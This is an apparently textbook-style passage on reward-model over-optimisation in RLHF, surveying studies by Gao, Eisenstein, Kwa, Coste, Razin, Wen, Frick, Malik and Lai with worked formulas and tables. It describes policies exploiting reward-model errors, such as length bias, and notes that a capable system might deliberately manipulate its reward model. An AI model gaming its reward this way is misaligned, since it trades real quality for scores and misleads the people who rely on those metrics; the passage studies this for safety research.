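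A different scorer can reveal the problem. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with two reward models, both scores rose during training, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues suspect that this gap understated the problem, because both reward models started from language models trained on the same text.

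To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of text they saw. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, so the policy was adapting to the quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

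### Replacing people with a larger reward model

Measuring the decline in detail with human judges would take a very large number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score, the gold reward, as correct.

They started with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters that answered a broad range of written instructions. They scored pairs of its answers with the gold model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and used the rest to train proxy reward models, which were smaller than the gold model and had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model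 at every stage. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

They measured how far each policy had moved from the start by

$$d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The square root is a natural scale because it can grow in proportion to the shift that optimisation causes. If optimisation shifted a bell curve by $s$ standard deviations without changing its shape, the KL divergence would be $s^2/2$, so its square root, $d$, would be proportional to $s$.

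The average gold reward closely followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the initial gain and $\beta$ controls how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The coefficients differ by method and reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. They chose the one for best-of-n sampling using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for $n$ up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for policies very close to the initial policy.

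### Where the peaks are

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

Take best-of-n sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. Gao and colleagues convert this to a number of samples with the formula

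$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

(Strictly, this is an upper bound, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out.) A KL divergence of 6.25 corresponds to an $n$ of about 1,400. The table also shows the proxy reward, assuming it rises by 1.5 for each unit of $d$. In the experiments, proxy rewards rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

| Samples per prompt | $d$ | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
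|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.85 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 1.16 |

Four samples give more than half of the largest possible gain, and a hundred give 94% of it. The peak is also very flat, so going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes much more computation but lowers the gold reward by only 0.09. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. With these coefficients, drawing too many samples in best-of-n sampling wastes computation but is unlikely to do much harm.

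Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. The policy that wrote about the gymnast and the fridge had a KL divergence of 250, which no feasible number of samples could reach. The KL divergence at which true quality peaks is also much more sensitive to the reward model. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the peak is at 106. Lowering $\beta$ by a sixth, to 0.125, moves it to 403. A KL divergence that was safe with one reward model therefore may not be safe with the next.

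### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so quality rose to a higher peak and began to fall only after more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model. The other coefficients changed smoothly with size, so they could predict the peak for one reward model from the results for others.

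More training data for the reward model also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but it did not over-optimise sooner. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster. They compared only these two sizes, both small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

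Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, whose main purpose is to prevent over-optimisation, worked only as a way of stopping early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without it, but the same gold reward. A team that saw this higher proxy reward after adding a penalty would therefore have made no real improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

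Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared policies with equal proxy rewards, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods as similar in quality when their average rewards were the same.

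A team can also collect new labels as the policy changes. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, and the coefficients stay the same, the curve for reinforcement learning gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. It would grow without limit as the stages got shorter, so the assumptions must fail at some point, and Gao and colleagues didn't test them. But the basic idea is sound, because labellers can reject the latest ways the policy has found to raise its reward without improving quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model partly on thousands of comparisons between summaries by policies trained against the earlier one.

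### When the gold standard is wrong

The gold model in this experiment is a reward model trained on human labels. It and the proxies started from related language models, so they can make the same mistakes, and any mistake they share would count as quality. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may be correlated and that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

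One example shows how far the gold model's scores can be from the truth. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge, although a person would say that the answer had gone from right to wrong.

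The experiment is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it peaks. The human judgments from the Reddit experiment support the same rise and fall. If the gold model shares the proxy's errors, the peak in a real project could come earlier than the formulas predict.

### Why noise shrinks a gain but doesn't reverse it

Even the simplest kind of error makes the true gain smaller than the measured one. Suppose the proxy reward is $X + Z$, where $X$ is the true quality of an output and $Z$ is independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Because the noise is independent, the covariance between $X$ and $X + Z$ is just $\text{Var}(X)$. Dividing by the variance of $X + Z$ gives the slope of the line that best predicts quality from reward, so

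$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality varies twice as much as the noise, in terms of variance, the ratio is two thirds. The summariser's gain of 0.20 becomes

$$0.20 \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.13$$

The measured gain consists of 0.13 quality ($\Delta q$) and 0.07 error ($\Delta e$). The expected win rate falls to about 53%. This loss is in addition to any sampling error, and scoring more posts won't reduce it. The formula also applies to the earlier example of random scores, where $\text{Var}(X)$ contributes nothing, the ratio is zero and the whole gain disappears.

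Here the ratio describes the outputs that the policy might write for the same post, because those are what optimisation chooses between.

The ratio is never negative and doesn't change as the reward rises. If the proxy gain doubles, the expected true gain doubles too, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls. That decline comes from $\beta$. In the table, the noise accounts for the difference between the proxy's 1.5 points per unit of $d$ and the $\alpha$ of 1.

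For quality to fall, the relationship between reward and quality must change as the policy moves. Suppose true quality depends on a summary's extra length $L$, in some convenient unit, as

$$q = L - \tfrac{1}{2}L^2$$

and labellers have only compared summaries with $L$ between 0 and 0.3. In that range, longer summaries are nearly always better, so the reward model learns $r = L$. At $L = 0.2$, the reward is 0.20 and the quality is 0.18, which looks excellent. At $L = 1$, quality peaks at 0.5. At $L = 2$, the reward is 2 and quality is back to 0, and at $L = 3$ it is −1.5. None of this depends on the post, so the reward on held-out posts would rise all the way.

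Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline in their experiment, though they didn't test the explanation directly. They had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They also say that a capable enough system might one day deliberately manipulate its reward model. Their policies were too weak for that, and their curves might not hold if it happened.

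### Rare but enormous errors

Independent noise can also cause a reversal if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. This is true of financial returns but not of a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty useless.

A policy can exploit such errors while hardly changing. Suppose the starting policy has one chance in a billion of writing an output that the reward model overrates by more than 1,000 points. A new policy raises this chance to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by more than 1 point, but its KL divergence is only

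$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{0.000000001} - 0.001 \approx 0.013$$

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, gaining one point from error alone would require a KL divergence of 0.5. The new policy differs very little from the original, and its outputs are no better. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely change the policy a lot.

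They also proved a similar result for filtering that keeps only outputs with a reward above some threshold. If errors have much heavier tails than quality, an output with an extremely high score is almost always an ordinary output with a huge error, so average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. But if the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

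A small held-out set would be a poor way to find these errors. If one output in a thousand accounts for the whole gain, a sample of 100 posts has a 90% chance of containing no such output. If the sample does contain one, the average rises by at least 10 points. Comparing the average with the median would reveal the problem only in that case.

Available reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly released ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random text. They also tested the larger one on text from a chat model, where its scores roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for text that the larger model would score extremely high. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, but the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny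 part of all possible text, so they can't rule out worse errors.

If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, as in the length example, where the most overrated summaries are also bad. This also fits the Reddit results better. Independent heavy-tailed errors can only bring quality back down to the starting policy's level, but the summaries about the gymnast and the fridge look much worse than that.

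True quality can stop improving as the reward rises, even if the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the model scores very good and very bad outputs correctly but overrates some mediocre ones and underrates others. If these errors are large enough, nearly all of the highest scores go to overrated mediocre outputs.

Capping the reward prevents any one error from dominating the average. But it also hides real differences between outputs that would score above the cap, and it doesn't correct faults like the bias toward longer outputs, which raises many scores by moderate amounts.

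### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining their scores. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises outputs on which the models disagree. Here is how the methods would treat two invented summaries, one of which fools a single reward model:

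| Summary | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Overrated | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.8 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The mean favours the overrated summary, while the two cautious methods favour the good one.

As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model (here with 7 billion parameters) acted as the gold standard, but Coste and colleagues also reversed 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious method showed any over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples. Taking the mean prevented over-optimisation with clean labels but not with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than that of single reward models. However, this was measured after heavy optimisation, when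 the gold reward for single models had already fallen from its peak, so a team that stopped earlier would gain less from using an ensemble.

In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the cautious ensemble methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance. The penalty was therefore useful alongside an ensemble, although Gao and colleagues had found that using it alone gave no benefit beyond early stopping.

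These results may be too optimistic about real labels, because random label errors are much easier to remove than errors that all the reward models share. Suppose $\text{Var}(X)$ is 1 and each reward model's error has a variance of 0.5, half of which is common to all of them. Averaging five models lowers the error variance to

$$0.25 + \frac{0.25}{5} = 0.30$$

The shrinkage ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.77, and the summariser's true gain from 0.13 to 0.15. Even an unlimited number of models couldn't raise the ratio above 0.80. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with shared errors either, since every model overrates the same outputs.

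Eisenstein and colleagues found this limit when they trained reward models on real human preferences. Ensembles generalised better than single reward models, and ensembles built from separately trained language models did better than those that shared one. But neither kind of ensemble prevented every fault. Summaries became too long when the reward was based on which summaries people preferred, and too short when it was based on factual consistency. Chat models trained for helpfulness overused certain formats. All the reward models in the ensemble had learned the same bias, so it did not show up as disagreement between them.

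Training several large language models from scratch is also expensive. Researchers have built cheaper ensembles by giving one shared model several output layers or small add-on modules. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that one comparison found the add-on modules more effective. But if sharing a language model makes errors more alike, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, these cheaper ensembles probably offer less protection than separately trained models.

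Newer methods build uncertainty into a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates the reward as a sum of many non-negative factors. The model estimates a range of likely values for each factor, and training pushes most factors towards zero. The aim is to drop features, such as length, that merely happen to go with good answers.

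This reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12 on a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. Duan and colleagues also report that best-of-n sampling over-optimised an ordinary reward model, while their model's scores continued to agree with the gold reward. That gold reward was again a model, so they added a small test in which two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers, one from a policy trained with the new reward model and one from the same policy before that training. One expert preferred the trained policy 26 times and the original 21 times. The other preferred the trained policy 25 times and the original 10 times. The remaining pairs were ties.

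The first expert's result is close to chance. More importantly, the experts never saw answers from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so we can't tell from the test whether the new method prevented any over-optimisation. Duan and colleagues also trained a second policy in the same way. It improved on five of eight standard tests, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by almost 12 points.

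## Does a reward model's accuracy predict the quality of the policy trained on it?

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy on it and ask people to judge the results. This is slow and expensive, so developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used reward-model benchmark, a public set of such comparisons. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer.

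Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that were almost equally accurate but often chose different summaries, which is one reason to doubt that a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts every wrong pair the same, but optimisation seeks out whatever scores highest, so some mistakes do far more damage than others.

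Suppose a policy can write 1,000 different summaries of a post, all equally likely, with true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Reward model A ranks them correctly, except that it gives the worst summary the highest score. It gets 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong, so it is 99.8% accurate. Reward model B sorts the summaries correctly into ten blocks of 100 but scores them at random within each block. It gets about half of the 49,500 within-block pairs wrong, so it is 95% accurate.

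The table gives the average true quality of the summary that each model selects:

| Samples per post | Model A (99.8% accurate) | Model B (95% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.95 |

The two reward models are equally good under light optimisation, but the more accurate one is useless under heavy optimisation because the policy ends up writing the worst summary every time. A held-out test would probably miss the fault, since only about two in 1,000 random pairs include that summary.

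A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy available. With no limit on sampling, regret is 1 for model A and 0.05 for model B. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Model A is an extreme case in which even the error on all possible pairs is low.

Benchmarks also consist mostly of other models' answers, while during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Researchers call accuracy on the policy's own outputs on-policy accuracy, and accuracy on other models' outputs off-policy accuracy. One reward model can have higher off-policy accuracy than another but lower on-policy accuracy.

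### Correct order, slow learning

Even a reward model that orders every pair correctly can be a poor choice for training, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved. Reinforcement learning makes an output more or less likely depending on how far its score is from the average for that prompt. Leaving out the KL penalty, the direction of the update is

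$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is that average. If all the outputs that the policy is likely to write score nearly the same, $r - \bar r$ is always close to zero and the policy barely changes.

Take a policy that writes three summaries of a post, each a third of the time:

| Summary | True quality | Score from model C | Score from model D |
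|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.8 |

Model C orders all three pairs correctly, while model D gets one wrong. If each summary has its own adjustable parameter, the policy's average true quality at first rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between score and quality. That covariance is 0.002 for model C and 0.06 for model D, so the policy initially improves 30 times as fast with the less accurate model. With enough training, though, the policy trained on model D writes only the fair summary, and its average quality returns to 0.5, where it started. The policy trained on model C eventually reaches 0.8.

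Razin and colleagues first put all reward models on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying model C's scores by 30 would remove its disadvantage. On a common scale, a small spread means that most of the reward model's range separates outputs this policy rarely produces. The same reward model can have a large spread for a different policy, so the best reward model may differ between policies.

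They measured the spread by the reward variance $V$, the variance of the scores for one prompt across the policy's outputs, averaged over prompts. They proved that the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum training time ten times as long. This bound holds for ordinary language models, but the theorems that compare reward models assume that each output has its own parameter, as in the example above.

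To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. They built five proxy reward models, which differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy itself, and a sixth that kept the gold model's order but squeezed its scores together. Four of the six had these properties:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
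|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark made of other models' outputs would rank the third reward model above the first, even though the third was the least accurate of all on the outputs that mattered for training.

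After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't establish a general rule, because there were only six reward models, and one was an artificial case with perfect accuracy and very low reward variance. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which reward models are included. They also found that a less accurate reward model lost its early lead if training went on long enough, because the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

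The rise in *proxy* reward correlated at 0.98 with reward variance and −0.93 with off-policy accuracy, so a large gain in reward may mean only that the reward model spreads its scores widely. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every starting policy, but not the largest rise in gold reward. Rewards on new prompts were nearly identical to those on training prompts, so testing on held-out prompts would not have revealed this mismatch between proxy and gold reward. A team therefore can't choose between two reward models by comparing their held-out gains.

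### From accuracy to expected improvement

Accuracy does have a simple relationship with true improvement if the reward model's errors are random. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked it out for the case in which true quality and errors are independent and both follow bell curves. In that case, a fixed fraction of any gain in reward is real. They solved their equations numerically, but a standard result about bell curves gives the answer directly. If a reward model has accuracy $a$, then

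$$\text{fraction} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

For the summariser's gain of 0.20, this gives:

| Accuracy | Fraction of the gain that is real | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Under these assumptions, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% nearly doubles the true gain. But $a$ is accuracy against true quality, for pairs of summaries that one policy wrote for the same post. Accuracy against human labels is lower because labellers make mistakes. If a labeller picks the better summary 79% of the time and the mistakes are independent of the reward model's, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% will match the label only 67% of the time. A benchmark score of 67% could therefore come from a fairly good reward model scored against noisy labels or a mediocre one scored against clean labels.

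Wen and colleagues then looked at how well accuracy predicts results in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. They let each reward model take a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they measured

$$\frac{\text{gold reward gained by training on the proxy}}{\text{gold reward gained by training on the gold model}}$$

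so a result of 0.6 would mean that the proxy delivered 60% of the possible gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of that size. But accuracy was still a poor guide to which reward model would produce the best policy. They ranked the policies and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model. This average was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for reinforcement learning. A policy that always came second would average 0.5.

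The bell-curve formula also failed for some pairings of proxy and gold model. With one gold model, quality hardly fell however hard the policy was optimised, as the formula predicts. With another, quality fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those paired with the first. Errors that depend on quality, the kind that produce over-optimisation, would explain this.

For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, but for reinforcement learning, it did so when the test paired very good answers with middling ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, so by the end it is mostly choosing among good answers.

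Accuracy also predicted best-of-n results better when the test prompts matched the task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Matching the prompts gave no such advantage with reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on outputs from the policy they were going to optimise, which seems to conflict with the previous experiment. The likely reason is that they varied their reward models by training them on reversed labels. This damages a reward model on all kinds of output, so any reasonable set of comparisons will reveal the damage. Razin and colleagues varied which outputs the reward models had learned from, so some were good on one kind of output and bad on another. Real reward models differ both in overall accuracy and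 in which kinds of output they judge well.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Both of those experiments used a reward model in place of people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies on different reward models and had real users judge the policies. The project produced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

One part of PPE is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The other part has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, each with 32 answers from a single model. This second part measures whether a reward model can pick out a correct answer from several produced by the same model, which is close to what it has to do when a policy is trained on it.

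Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The base model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the "chosen" answer, and the answer at a randomly chosen rank became the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusted the policy to favour the chosen answers. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote after training began.

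The nine policies and three unmodified models then competed with one another on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes. The scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way:

| Reward model | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
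| *No further training* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement, even though all nine had done well on RewardBench. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last. The 44-point gap between first and last means users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time.

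Accuracy on the Arena votes predicted these scores better than any other type of measure Frick and colleagues tried, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. How well a reward model's scores ranked the 20 chat models that had written the answers in the voting data had almost no correlation with the results. Training depends on telling which of one chatbot's answers is better, and a reward model can rank chatbots well without being able to do this. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the scores slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

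RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but this doesn't mean that a high score is harmful. The nine reward models all came from the upper part of the RewardBench ranking, so there was little difference between them for the score to measure. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to this widely used benchmark, much as companies picked their best private variant for the Arena leaderboard.

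### How certain is a correlation from nine models?

Each reward model contributes a single point to the correlation, however many people vote. The usual way to find a confidence interval is to transform the correlation $r$ so that its error roughly follows a bell curve:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.77$ and nine reward models, $z$ is 1.02 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{6} = 0.41$. The 95% interval for $z$ is

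$$1.02 \pm 1.96 \times 0.41 = 0.22 \text{ to } 1.82$$

Converted back into correlations, these limits are 0.22 and 0.95, so accuracy could be an excellent predictor of what users will prefer or quite a bad one.

More votes would hardly help, because the nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points and the error in each is only about 5. Frick and colleagues would have needed about 39 reward models, and a policy trained on each, to raise the lower confidence limit from 0.22 to 0.60 if the correlation stayed the same.

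The true correlation is probably somewhat lower than 0.77, because the study compared more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt type. If these were all independent and unrelated to the results, the highest correlation would still reach about 0.75 by chance. But the measures overlap heavily, and accuracy was the obvious one to try first, so the exaggeration is likely to be much smaller than this calculation suggests.

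### A benchmark that predicts selection but not training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used many more reward models. Its benchmark replaces RewardBench's pairs with sets of four answers, only one of which is right in most categories, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

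They first tested best-of-16 sampling. The policy Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Across the reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result of the selected answers. By the formula above, the 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91, though it should be wider because many of the reward models were variants trained by the same team.

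Malik and colleagues deliberately used a weak policy. They tried stronger models, but too many of the models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had little to choose between. The 0.87 therefore applies where choosing well can improve results a lot. A better reward model may make much less difference for a policy that already answers most prompts correctly.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tests, so the last two columns can't be compared with each other.

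| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones built from Tulu models | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones built from Tulu models | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu but trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

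The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them differ by only 1.2, which could easily be luck in training. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.26. With best-of-16 sampling, the correlation for the same nine models is 0.72, so the plateau in training results isn't simply due to the reward models being too similar.

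Part of it may come from how Malik and colleagues reported the results. For each reward model, they tried several settings and kept the best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then got worse was scored at its peak. A reward model that leads to early over-optimisation can therefore look as good as one that doesn't, although a team that trained for a fixed time would notice the difference.

The correlation over all 17 reward models is about 0.72, but this is almost entirely due to one model, which had a benchmark score of 6.1 and made the policy far worse. Without it, the correlation is about 0.21. The poor reward models included some that the team had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Detecting those is useful for catching broken reward models, but developers usually need to choose between good ones.

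The last row of the table is the most surprising. The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best answers in best-of-16 sampling, yet training on them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The Llama and Tulu models are fairly similar, since they share a base model and differ only in their later training.

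Malik and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but the best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models could judge the starting policy's answers. The models may have scored those answers too close together, which would slow training but not affect best-of-n sampling, because that depends only on the order of the scores. Or they may have misjudged the new kinds of answer that the policy wrote later. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model and applying them to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

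The same pattern appeared with RewardBench, both parts of PPE and another benchmark. The Llama-based reward models scored highly on all of them. Better test questions are therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because the result depends on the match between the reward model and the policy.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are generative. They write out their reasoning about two answers before giving a verdict, so researchers can check both the reasoning and the verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also improved on outside tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B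 collapsed.

RRM-32B was right for bad reasons more often than Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For instance, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply had bullet points. A policy trained on that judge can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

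Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reasoning matches too:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with bad reasoning})$$

For RRM-32B this is $0.747 \times 0.41 = 0.31$, and for Qwen3-14B it is $0.741 \times 0.60 = 0.44$. The products are far apart even though the first factors are nearly equal.

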